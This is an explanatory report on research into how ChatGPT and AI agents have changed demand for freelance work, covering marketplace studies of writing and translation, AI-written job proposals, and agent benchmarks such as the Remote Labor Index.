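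Liu, Xu and colleagues tracked about 132,000 freelancers who were bidding both before and after ChatGPT's release. Those who had relied most on exposed work shifted towards programming, where the average job paid 44% more. Most of the shift came from freelancers with top ratings or good past earnings. The study counted programming as exposed work, so these moves did not distort the comparison group, but they increased competition among programmers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Yiu and co-authors found some freelancers bid on fewer jobs or left the platform.

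This is a particular problem for Hui and colleagues, who took each freelancer's occupation from profiles collected in April 2023. A copywriter who had relabelled herself a marketing consultant by then would be in the comparison group, and one who had closed her account would be missing from the data. Both cases would probably make the losses look smaller than they were.

Counts of postings are less vulnerable. A writer who retrains as a designer doesn't change how many design jobs clients post.

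But clients also move their money between types of work. A café owner who stops paying for menu descriptions may spend the savings on photographs. Writing then loses a posting and photography gains one, and the method counts that gain as a further loss for writing. The 24% fall found by Teutloff and colleagues would therefore be too large if ChatGPT caused any of the 17% growth in unaffected postings.

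#### The slump after the pandemic

Online business boomed during the pandemic and cooled in 2022, just before ChatGPT arrived. This slowdown would distort a comparison between exposed work and other work only if it hurt exposed work more. This is possible, since firms often cut marketing, which includes some exposed work, when money is tight.

A marketing slump is unlikely to explain most of the loss. If the slump had hit writers hardest, they should have begun falling behind before November 2022, but they didn't. Liu, Xu and colleagues found no effect when they analyzed the data as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier. In the postings that Teutloff and colleagues studied, unaffected work was growing. Demand for translation also fell more for Western European languages, which language models handle well, than for Arabic and Hebrew, a pattern that a marketing slump would not obviously produce.

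#### Work that leaves the platform

A client who stops posting writing jobs may be using ChatGPT, giving the work to an employee, or hiring a favourite writer outside the platform. Platform records look the same in all three cases. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research by the economist John Horton, who found that people rarely use several platforms at once and that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other. His research predates ChatGPT, so it provides only limited evidence about what clients did after its release.

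A freelancer who depends on the platform loses the job whether it moved elsewhere or disappeared. The distinction matters more for anyone who wants to use these estimates to measure how much paid writing has disappeared from the economy.

### How the joint study compares

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the joint study, also finds falling demand for writing. In early 2023, content writing's share of ChatGPT use was about three times its share of Upwork postings. Over the next two years, content writing postings fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, their share of postings dropped by another 0.57 percentage points, or nearly a third, to 1.27%. The decline therefore continued well after the economists' data end.

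Chin and colleagues looked for the same pattern across 63 subcategories. They divided each one's share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 by its share of Upwork postings in early 2023 to measure how much people use ChatGPT for that work relative to hiring freelancers. In 43 subcategories, either ChatGPT use was relatively high and the share of postings fell, or use was relatively low and the share rose.

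The study found that postings grew less in subcategories with higher ChatGPT use, and the way it measured use and growth makes this finding more convincing. Both measures are divided by the subcategory's share of postings in early 2023. If that share happened to be unusually low, both measures would be too high. Random variation would therefore tend to make ChatGPT use and growth rise together, which is the opposite of what the study found.

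Still, they call their results descriptive and do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. Their baseline begins after ChatGPT's release, so they can't check whether writing was already losing share before the release, and they miss any fall immediately after it. They also measure ChatGPT use at the end of the period, so cause and effect could be reversed. For example, a firm might stop hiring writers because of budget cuts and turn to ChatGPT as a result.

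The joint study found a 52% gap in fixed-price budgets, but the before-and-after data from Teutloff and colleagues show no similar gap. Budgets for complementary work barely changed relative to unaffected work, and budgets for substitutable work fell by about 12%, just short of statistical significance. But those results cover whole fields, while the 52% gap is within subcategories, so both could be right.

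New before-and-after estimates would be most useful for web development. Its share of Upwork postings fell by 1.98 percentage points between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, more than any other subcategory's, yet it accounts for only 0.46% of the ChatGPT conversations in the study. These conversations, like the ChatGPT data OpenAI released in October, probably miss much of programmers' use of AI, so the small share doesn't show that AI has little effect on web development. Web development may have passed the inflection point that Qiao and colleagues described. However, mobile development's share of postings rose by 2.27 points over the same year, which is hard to explain if AI is replacing programmers in general. Upwork could investigate by comparing monthly postings for both, starting before 2022, around the release of each major coding tool.

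## Which freelancers clients choose

A writer can lose work because clients post fewer writing jobs or because they hire somebody else. Most of the before-and-after comparisons measured the amount of work. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) examined who gets it, following 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They concluded that in work exposed to AI, demand now depends less on a freelancer's experience and reputation and more on price.

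Economists call this the commoditization of labor. A client may come to care as little about which translator checks an AI-translated manual as a baker does about which farm grew the wheat in his flour. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model how this could affect pay. In their model, when firms standardise tasks, the result depends less on the worker's quality. Productivity rises, but each worker becomes easier to replace, which weakens her bargaining position and can lower her wage.

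### From profiles to predictions

Siddiq and Zhang collected every searchable Upwork profile in March 2026 and kept those of freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022. They divided each profile into four parts. Self-presentation is mainly the title, description and skill tags the freelancer chooses. Credentials are education, past jobs and portfolio. Reputation is the freelancer's record on Upwork, including feedback, ratings and badges. These three are the human capital signals, or what a profile shows about ability. The fourth part is price, the posted hourly rate.

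A language model converted the text of each signal into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the numbers for "legal translator" are close to those for "I translate contracts". This meant the researchers did not have to decide in advance whether, for example, a degree in French matters.

For each quarter, the researchers then fitted a regression to predict how many contracts each freelancer won, using the profile embeddings, the posted rate and a few other variables such as average rating. They made each prediction with a model fitted to other freelancers, so it couldn't memorise that freelancer's number of contracts. The profiles explained about a third of the variation in demand.

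The next step was to work out how much each part of a profile contributed to the prediction, which is awkward because the parts overlap. Suppose the model predicts 0.65 for a freelancer it knows nothing about, 0.85 from her reputation alone, 0.70 from her price alone, and 0.95 from both. Reputation adds 0.20 if the model learns it first and 0.25 if it learns the price first, so its contribution is the average, 0.225. By the same reasoning, price contributes 0.075. Together they account for the whole 0.30 by which she exceeds the average. Statisticians call these contributions Shapley values. With four parts, Siddiq and Zhang had to fit 16 versions of the model, one for each combination, to get

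predicted demand = average + self-presentation + credentials + reputation + price

Finally, they used difference-in-differences to compare how the contributions changed in more and less exposed work. Their exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model alone could speed up by at least half. Translation scored highest, and audio production scored zero.

### What a fall in importance means

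| Most exposed work, relative to unexposed work | Since ChatGPT's release | Final year of data |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Importance of human capital signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Importance of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The importance of self-presentation fell by 2.8%, credentials by 2.4% and reputation by 2.9%. These figures are for translation, an extreme case. For a freelancer with average exposure to AI, the same estimate implies a fall in demand of only about 2%.

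The 7.8% figure means that a translator's profile now adds less to the model's prediction of how many contracts she will win. It does not measure a pay cut, because Siddiq and Zhang measured demand by the number of contracts, regardless of their value. They had only one posted rate per freelancer, from March 2026, so they could not have detected a general fall in rates.

The measure can't show even that a characteristic became "less important" to clients. If ChatGPT halved the work available to every translator, but clients chose among translators exactly as before, the model would learn that people with "translator" in their title win few contracts. The contribution of self-presentation would then fall for all translators. Credentials and reputation would fall too, because past jobs and contracts also reveal that someone is a translator. Hourly rate would be less affected, because a rate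 of $25 reveals much less about a person's occupation.

Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge part of this problem. The four contributions add up to predicted demand, so together they have to fall about as much as demand does. The researchers put more weight on the fact that the contributions of all three signals fell while that of price rose. But that is roughly what one would expect if the three signals indicate a freelancer's occupation and price mostly doesn't. UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research, *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, was too quick to conclude that the shift was "not simply the result of fewer jobs being available".

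The measured rise in the importance of price is also ambiguous. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with higher rates won more contracts, so a low rate could lower the model's prediction. If translators and writers charge less than average, and rates came to predict demand less well across Upwork, their low rates would lower the prediction by less. The measure would then show price becoming more important in exposed work, even though it had become less important everywhere.

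The 7% fall in demand is easier to interpret, but it is probably too small, for the same reason that Hui and colleagues' 2% is. Siddiq and Zhang used the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts, and freelancers won no contracts in 52% of the quarters. A freelancer who wins one contract every other quarter and then loses a fifth of her work would appear to have lost about 7% on this scale.

The comparison group also suggests that the true loss was larger. It includes graphic designers, who lost work after image generators appeared, and this makes translators' relative losses look smaller. Graphic design still has an exposure score of zero, because the scores consider only what a language model can do. UCLA Anderson Review suggested that such jobs "seem safe", at least for now.

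### Strong profiles and low prices

Siddiq and Zhang ran two more tests that bear more closely on whom clients choose, because they compare freelancers with one another. For the first, they split the sample in half by how much each freelancer's human capital signals had added to demand before ChatGPT. For the second, they split it in half by posted rate.

Freelancers with strong signals had always won more contracts than those with weak ones. After ChatGPT, their lead narrowed by 6.2% more in the work most exposed to AI than in unexposed work, and by 10.3% more in the final year. The lead of expensive freelancers over cheap ones narrowed by 3.2%, which could easily be chance, and by 7.9% in the final year. UCLA Anderson Review reported the last figure as a 7.9% increase in contracts for cheaper freelancers, but the gap could also have narrowed because expensive freelancers lost contracts.

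The shrinking lead of freelancers with strong profiles is weaker evidence of a change in clients' preferences than it seems, again because of the logarithm. Suppose one freelancer wins a contract every quarter and another wins one every five quarters. If both lose a fifth of their work, the gap between them shrinks by 0.11 on the researchers' scale, even though clients' preferences have not changed. Siddiq and Zhang found about the same narrowing for the final year. This problem affects the price result less, because expensive freelancers had a smaller lead to begin with.

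The sample of 49,610 freelancers also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because everyone in a subcategory has the same exposure score and there are only 102 subcategories. A few unusual subcategories could account for the result. To test this, the researchers shuffled the scores among subcategories 2,000 times. In 12% of the shuffles, the price change was at least as large as the actual final-year result, and in 17%, the change for strong profiles was at least as large as the actual one. Both changes appeared together in the expected direction in only 0.5% of the shuffles, which is stronger evidence that the pattern was not due to chance.

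Clients may not have changed whom they choose, however. Siddiq and Zhang don't observe postings or proposals, so they can't tell whether a client passed over an experienced translator or the translator never applied. Experienced freelancers may have found clients elsewhere or stopped bidding on small jobs. The sample also excludes anyone who joined after 2022, so if clients replaced an established copywriter with a newcomer, the data would show only the copywriter's loss.

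Hui and colleagues' evidence that a good record did not protect writers is consistent with these results. Experienced freelancers in exposed fields have probably lost some of their advantage, but the size of the loss is very uncertain.

### Narrower differences in ability

Siddiq and Zhang favour the explanation that clients expect AI to make freelancers more alike. In several experiments they cite, AI improved weaker workers' work more than stronger workers'. If a mediocre copywriter with ChatGPT can write a product description almost as well as an excellent copywriter, clients have little reason to pay more for the excellent one.

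The researchers argue that the move towards cheaper freelancers supports this explanation. If clients had started to rely more on high prices as a sign of quality, demand should have moved towards expensive freelancers. That is a fair argument, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that freelancers differ as much as ever and clients can no longer tell who is good. In that case, clients would also have good reason to hire the cheaper applicant.

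### Applications that anyone can write

Before ChatGPT, clients could learn something about an applicant from a carefully written proposal because it took effort to write. An applicant who had read the brief and thought about the job could show it in two or three sentences, while someone sending the same text to fifty clients couldn't. Galdin, one of the economists who studied this change, told the Tuck School of Business in *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

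In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted on the marketplace Freelancer between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant understood the task's goal, and gave most weight to the criteria that measured tailoring to the job. They also measured the time between an applicant's first click on a posting and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT. That was apparently long enough to be informative.

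In that earlier period, a noticeably better-tailored proposal (one standard deviation above another) improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting her bid by $25.67. In the months after March 2024, the same difference in tailoring helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Proposals written with the marketplace's own AI tool scored, on average, more than twice as high for tailoring as those from before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer to write scored lower.

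After ChatGPT was released, well-tailored proposals also stopped predicting which freelancers would finish the job with a five-star rating. The time a freelancer spent on an application was still a good predictor, almost as good as before. This suggests that freelancers still differed in ways that mattered to clients, but that their proposals no longer showed it. It is some evidence against the idea that AI had made coders interchangeable by mid-2024, although only for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

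Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information. In their simulation, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%, partly because able freelancers tended to require higher pay and so lost jobs when clients compared freelancers mainly on price.

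These results come from a simulation, not from measurements of what ChatGPT did. Proposals on Freelancer lost much but not all of their value, and the model's estimates of ability are based on how freelancers bid and how much effort they put into applying. The simulation does show that able freelancers can lose their advantage even if AI doesn't narrow differences in ability. In that case, the market would look commoditized, but clients would get worse work.

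#### Reputation as a substitute

Clients who can't trust a proposal may rely more on things AI can't write. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the months around April 2023, when Freelancer gave some paying members a tool that drafts a proposal in one click. The link between tailoring a proposal to the job and getting a reply weakened by 52%, and by more among clients who had hired recently. The link between reputation and getting a reply strengthened by 22%. Bids and wages didn't noticeably change.

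Galdin and Silbert found the same shift towards reputation. By 2024, clients valued a one-standard-deviation increase in a freelancer's reputation as much as a bid about $46 lower, up from $28 before ChatGPT. Their sensitivity to price had barely changed.

This conflicts with Siddiq and Zhang's finding that reputation became less important and price more important. The kind of work may explain part of the conflict. Siddiq and Zhang score most software development as barely exposed to AI, so some of the coding jobs on Freelancer resemble their comparison group more than their exposed group. If reputation began to matter more for coders and mattered the same for translators, its importance for translators would have fallen relative to coders. Their data also run almost two years longer, and clients may have cared more about reputation in 2024 than they do now. Their measure may also reflect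 falling demand for an occupation more than how clients choose within it, as the example of the translators showed.

Other experiments support the view that AI makes applications less useful for judging candidates, though they found a smaller effect. Cowgill and co-authors found that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4–9%, according to Columbia Business School. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

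The evidence that written applications have become less informative is stronger than the evidence that clients see freelancers as interchangeable. Less informative applications can explain why self-presentation matters less, and perhaps why clients choose cheaper freelancers more often. They can't easily explain why credentials and reputation would matter less, since AI doesn't give freelancers a long record of good reviews. If a better measure confirms that credentials and reputation do matter less, narrower differences in ability would be the more natural explanation.

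Data on client satisfaction would help to distinguish between these two explanations. If AI has narrowed differences in ability, clients who hire cheaper translators should be as happy with the work as they were with expensive ones. If clients are choosing without knowing who is good, more of them should be leaving poor ratings or paying someone else to redo the job.

The explanations also have different consequences for beginners. Newcomers with low rates benefit if clients think any competent person with AI can do the job, but struggle if clients rely on reputation, because they have none. Careful use of AI may help them a little. Cui and colleagues found that freelancers submitted most AI-drafted proposals with little or no editing, and that the same freelancer was more likely to get an offer after spending longer on the draft. That may be partly because freelancers spent longer on the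 jobs that suited them best.

### Larger budgets and cheaper freelancers

The joint study found that fixed-price budgets were 52% higher on AI-related postings than on similar postings. This doesn't contradict Siddiq and Zhang's finding that clients increasingly choose on price, because the two results describe different jobs. Siddiq and Zhang cover all the work that freelancers in exposed fields do, including ordinary translation for clients who never mention AI.

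Suppose clients in a writing subcategory used to sign 100 contracts at $200 each, and now sign 80 ordinary ones at $150 and 10 AI-related ones at $228. The AI-related contracts are worth 52% more than the ordinary ones, but a writer who looked only at that figure would miss that the number of contracts has fallen by 10% and that most writers earn less per job.

Some AI-related work may have widened the gap Siddiq and Zhang measured. They give integrating AI into software an exposure score of 0.053, compared with 0.8 for translation, because the score reflects whether a language model can do the task, not whether it involves AI. When a retailer hires a developer to build a chatbot, the contract adds to demand for work the researchers treat as almost unexposed, so demand for translation falls further behind by comparison.

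Contract counts also don't measure how much each contract is worth. A translator who replaces ten $100 jobs with two $1,000 projects has doubled her income, but Siddiq and Zhang would record a steep fall in demand for her. If experienced freelancers have moved towards fewer, larger projects, their shrinking lead in contracts would overstate what they have lost.

A client who posts a large budget can still hire the cheapest acceptable applicant. Posted budgets and lists of completed contracts don't show whether clients with AI-related projects choose more experienced freelancers than other clients do, because neither includes the applicants who were turned down.

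## Trials of AI on paid freelance projects

Marketplace records show what clients bought, which can differ a lot from what AI could have done for them. Several research groups have tested AI directly on jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. They give an AI agent (a model that can use software and work through many steps on its own) the same brief and files, and judge its work against the freelancer's.

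SWE-Lancer, an early trial that OpenAI published in February 2025, tested whether AI models could earn $1 million from software jobs on Upwork. It is now mostly of historical interest because much stronger models have replaced the ones it tested and software is only one part of freelancing.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of work in *Remote Labor Index*. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, or Scale AI, a data company. They advertised on Upwork for freelancers in 43 kinds of work, hired 358, and bought samples of their past jobs for an average of $41 each. They collected 550 samples this way, added about 30 projects from elsewhere online, and kept 240 of these.

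Each project consists of a brief, the client's files and the finished work. One client wanted five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds with a replaceable battery. Another wanted a browser game in which players merge falling objects. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. Completion times were similar to those in a sample of 275 ordinary Upwork jobs.

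The projects are also less typical because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months for results, as search engine optimisation does. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs, and they also left out mobile development. Content writing has been losing share on Upwork, while mobile development has been gaining it.

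The briefs are also more complete than most clients would write. The researchers checked that each one included everything needed to finish the job, and asked the freelancer for anything missing. This made the test fair to the agents, which were told not to ask questions. On an ordinary job, a good freelancer would ask the client about missing details, such as whether a shop's logo has to work on a van.

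#### How people judged the work

Three judges compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority whether it met the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that passed. Judges spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison and could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

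The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every pass, then looked through 50 randomly chosen comparisons for AI work that the judges had wrongly failed. They found none, but the error rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate 50 comparisons in a row would contain no errors about one time in 20 (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). The best agent scored only 2.5%, so its true score could have been two or three times as high, though still low.

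A perfect score is probably also the wrong standard. A second freelancer working from the same briefs would do some of the jobs worse than the first did, particularly since freelancers choosing samples to sell would tend to pick work they were proud of.

#### Why the first agents failed

Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed six of the 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, and GPT-5 completed four. The six projects Manus completed were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects, so they were cheaper than average.

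Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. One deliverable could have several faults. An agent might deliver eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, or draw a house that changed shape from one view to the next. Many of these faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the files. Mazeika and colleagues attributed many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work.

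The successes included logos, adverts, reports, interactive charts and a surprising amount of audio work, such as separating a singer's voice from the backing track. Siddiq and Zhang counted audio production as unexposed to AI, but an agent can run audio software in addition to writing text, so their comparison group may have been more exposed than their scores suggest.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Published | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
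|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Fable 5's first reported score was slightly higher, at 16.1% (Clark, *Import AI 464*, 2026). That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the missing projects.

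The models improved a great deal, but they also had better tools and more computing power. In the 2025 tests, agents could spend at most $30 per project and spent $2.34 on average. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics processor when they needed one. The spending limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Some of the rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore comes from the changed conditions, so the table is a poor guide to how fast the models themselves improved. This hardly matters to a client, who can buy the tools as well as the model.

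Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports November scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 17.9% for the previous Fable model, 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be due to chance, although with only 240 projects, its score has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

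The score more than doubled between two versions of the same model, but the jump may overstate how much better AI became at freelance work in general. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects, and lists 3D worlds, hardware components, animations and videos with sound among the things it can make. The index includes many projects of this kind. A model that learned to handle 3D and video would gain much more on them than on work such as bookkeeping.

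Tests at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, support some caution. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that their colleagues do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each earned an average of 65% of the available marks. The same models completed 17.9% and 20.8%, respectively, of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests use different tasks, and Epoch gives credit for partly finished work while the Remote Labor Index gives none. If a job has four requirements and an agent independently meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all four only about 18% of the time.

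In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested those two newer models and four others. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

### Simple jobs and expert feedback

Upwork built its own trial, *UpBench* (2025), from 322 jobs on its marketplace, including translation, transcription, data collection, design and coding. Upwork's researchers chose simple, well-defined jobs, so an agent should do much better on them than on a three-week architecture project. The same agent could score high on UpBench and low on the Remote Labor Index.

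UpBench also marks work differently, breaking each job into criteria and grading them one by one. Mazeika and colleagues tried this but stopped because work could meet every criterion and still be too poor for a client to accept, particularly in design. A list of criteria works better for a transcription, where the words are either right or wrong, than for a logo.

UpBench also includes feedback from human experts, which brings it closer to how freelancing works. Clients usually say what is wrong with a draft and expect a better one, rather than rejecting it outright. An agent's score on its first attempt therefore understates what a client could get from it by giving feedback.

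Expert feedback takes time, though. If an agent completes 50 of 100 jobs on its first attempt and another 20 after an expert comments on its work, Upwork could fairly describe this as a 40% increase in completed jobs. But an expert has to review all 100 drafts to find the bad ones. At 15 minutes a draft, that takes 25 hours, or 75 minutes for each extra job completed. That would be hard to justify on a $60 job but well worth it on a $600 one.

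Upwork sells the services of human experts, so it has an interest in showing that agents need them. The critic agent that the Center for AI Safety used in July challenges that view, because it improved the work without human feedback. However, when the Center tried to replace its human judges, it found that the agent could do only some of the checking.

### Who checks the work

The Center built an automated judge that opened the files and assessed whether a client would accept them. The judge ranked the models well, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it passed.

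In one of those projects, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the model's flaws.

Fable 5 did better at redrawing an engagement ring with a new centre stone. The ring looks professional at first, but the prongs that hold the stone are badly designed. A jeweller would notice this, but the buyer probably would not. That is a good reason to pay a freelancer who uses AI, even when the AI does most of the work, because the freelancer knows what to look for and the client can complain to the freelancer about a missed flaw.

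Clients seemed to feel much the same when Upwork surveyed 673 of them in October 2024. About 66% expressed high trust in work by freelancers using AI, compared with 26% for work by AI alone. The margin of error was under four points.

It is less clear how many people this describes. The survey covered Upwork's clients, who still hired freelancers, so it would have missed anyone who had switched entirely to ChatGPT. It is also more than two years old. The clients were judging AI a year before Manus completed 2.5% of projects, so their low trust in AI working alone was reasonable. It is unclear whether they would give the same answer about a model that completes two projects in five.

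### Why a success rate is not a share of jobs lost

It is tempting to read 41.3% as the share of freelance work that AI is about to take. The cost of trying AI is one reason that this is wrong. A client who tries it first pays for the attempt, and if it fails she still has to hire someone. Trying AI is worthwhile only if

cost of the attempt < chance of success × freelancer's price

Suppose an attempt costs $20 in computing and takes an hour of the client's time, which she values at $40. She spends that hour giving the extra instructions an AI needs and checking its output.

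| Chance of success | Smallest job on which trying AI first saves money |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $2,400 |
| 15.8% | $380 |
| 41.3% | $145 |

The median project in the Remote Labor Index cost $200. At 2025 success rates, it would not have been worthwhile for this client to try AI on most of the projects, but at the latest rate it would be. A steady rise in scores could therefore have almost no effect on hiring at first, then a large effect when trying AI becomes worthwhile for many clients at about the same time.

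If she misses a fault in one attempt out of 20, and the bad work costs her $1,000 before she pays a freelancer to redo it, each attempt costs $50 more on average. With a 41.3% chance of success, the smallest worthwhile job is then about $266, and she is better off hiring a freelancer for the median project.

Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of savings, which they call autoflation, that leaves out most of these costs. It is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the client uses the cheapest method that works for each:

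autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the freelancers' prices)

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700. If an agent completes only the $200 one, for $10, the total falls from $1,000 to $810, and autoflation is 19%. But a client can't know in advance which project the agent will complete. If she pays $10 to try it on each project and spends $20 worth of time checking each result, her total cost is $890, a saving of 11%. Autoflation is useful for tracking the price of work that AI can do, but it overstates what clients would save.

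Clients have some idea of what AI is good at. Its chance of success is much higher than average for a logo and lower than average for a set of construction drawings. This is why AI could take work from illustrators and copywriters even though its average score on the index was close to zero.

Job size is a worse guide to whether AI can do a project. The Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects in the index that had taken a professional longer. Upwork's executives have said AI is hurting small contracts, which Huxiu attributes to small jobs being the easiest for AI to do. An explanation that fits the index better is that clients are more willing to risk using AI on a $60 poster because they lose little money if it is bad.

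The share of jobs lost could also be higher than the success rate. Judges passed AI work only if it was at least as good as the professional's, but plenty of clients would accept worse work. A café owner, for example, may use a menu she made with AI, knowing it is slightly worse than a designer's, because it was free and quick to make. That menu would be a failure on the index, even though the designer lost the job.

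A freelancer does not always lose work when AI can complete a project. The freelancer can run the same model, check the result and deliver an 11-hour project in three hours. The client still posts the job and pays a person, though the price may soon fall. In its 2025 research, Upwork classed 71% of freelancers' AI use as help with work they were doing and 29% as automation.

Recent data also provide no simple way to convert a score on the index into a change in demand for freelance work. Upwork postings fell by 27% between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while the best published score on the index was below 5%. These figures are compatible, since the economy accounts for an unknown part of the fall and the index leaves out writing. However, they show that a benchmark can't replace a client survey or a count of contracts.

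### Older market data and newer models

The joint study's price and hours data end in April 2026, when the best published score on the index was no higher than 4.17%, or one project in 24. The study found that AI-related contracts involve 41% more hours, in a market where clients who wanted a finished 3D model or video nearly always needed a person to make it.

Better agents could raise or lower that figure. A freelancer who can hand the routine parts of a chatbot project to Fable 5.2 will log fewer hours on it. But clients may stop posting simple AI-related jobs that they can now do themselves, leaving the longer ones. The average could then rise even as freelancers as a group lost work. The 52% gap in budgets is ambiguous for the same reason.

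Demand for freelance work can change within months of a new AI product's launch. Upwork reported in June 2025 that freelancers' earnings from market research and data extraction had suffered after OpenAI's February launch of Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Upwork did not compare these fields with ones the tool didn't affect, so the timing may be partly a coincidence. The link is still plausible, because Deep Research does much of what those clients were paying for.

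The economists' estimates are older still, and their data on text and image generators end in 2023. They remain good evidence of what ChatGPT did to writers, but much weaker evidence that work outside writing and translation is safe, because the AI of the time could not do most of the work they counted as unaffected. Video editing alone appears as a skill on nearly one in five Upwork postings, and video is one of the largest categories in the Remote Labor Index. The estimates gave video editors some reason for reassurance in 2024, but agents now complete two in five of the index's projects. A better guide to an editor's prospects now is how many of her clients could recognise a bad edit without her.

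## What employment records say about work beyond freelancing

Most skilled workers are employees, and employment records show a somewhat different pattern from Siddiq and Zhang's results from Upwork. In its July release, Upwork called freelancers' earnings and behaviour a "reliable early signal" of where the wider labour market is heading. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) goes further and treats Siddiq and Zhang's results as a warning to skilled workers everywhere.

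### Why freelancing might change first

A client can stop buying freelance work without dismissing anyone. When the shop owner's contract for weekly reports ends, she can try ChatGPT and post the job again if the results are bad. To replace a salaried analyst, she would have to lay him off, then recruit someone new if ChatGPT did the job badly.

Hui and colleagues chose to study Upwork partly because AI can take over some of an employee's tasks and leave the job in place. They point out in a Brookings article that an employee's job also includes meetings, emails and managing people. Employment contracts are also slow to change. OpenAI suggests that some effects of AI may appear first in hiring and entry-level openings rather than in layoffs.

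Hiring can fall for at least a year without reducing the total number of staff. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational firms as they adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Early adopters had already been hiring more than other firms, so the researchers used differences in the firms' software purchasing schedules, which were fixed in advance and led some to adopt Copilot sooner than others. After a year, adoption had cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, mostly in junior roles with a lot of coding, but had no effect on departures or on the total number of technical staff.

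Suppose a firm has 100 developers, and each quarter four leave and four join. If it cuts hiring by 29%, it hires about three and still ends the quarter with about 99 developers. On a freelance marketplace, where nearly all work begins with a new hire, the same cut would soon remove close to 29% of the work.

### Why freelancing might mislead

Freelance work may also be unusually easy to automate. In *Automation is coming for the gig economy*, a column for the Financial Times, Sarah O'Connor (2026) argues that platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr made work vulnerable to automation by dividing jobs into remote tasks that require no knowledge of the organisation and no personal relationships. If a stranger can follow a brief, a language model often can too. Employees know things that nobody would think to put in a brief, such as which customers regularly threaten to leave but stay.

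The buyers differ as well. The owner of a small firm can quickly decide to replace a freelancer with ChatGPT, while a bank may need approval from its lawyers and security staff. Freelancers also compete with people all over the world. India and the Philippines supply the most work on Upwork by value after the United States, according to the company filing that Makhana Mornings cites. If more bids from designers in Manila lower the price of a freelance logo, they pose only a small threat to a staff designer in Chicago.

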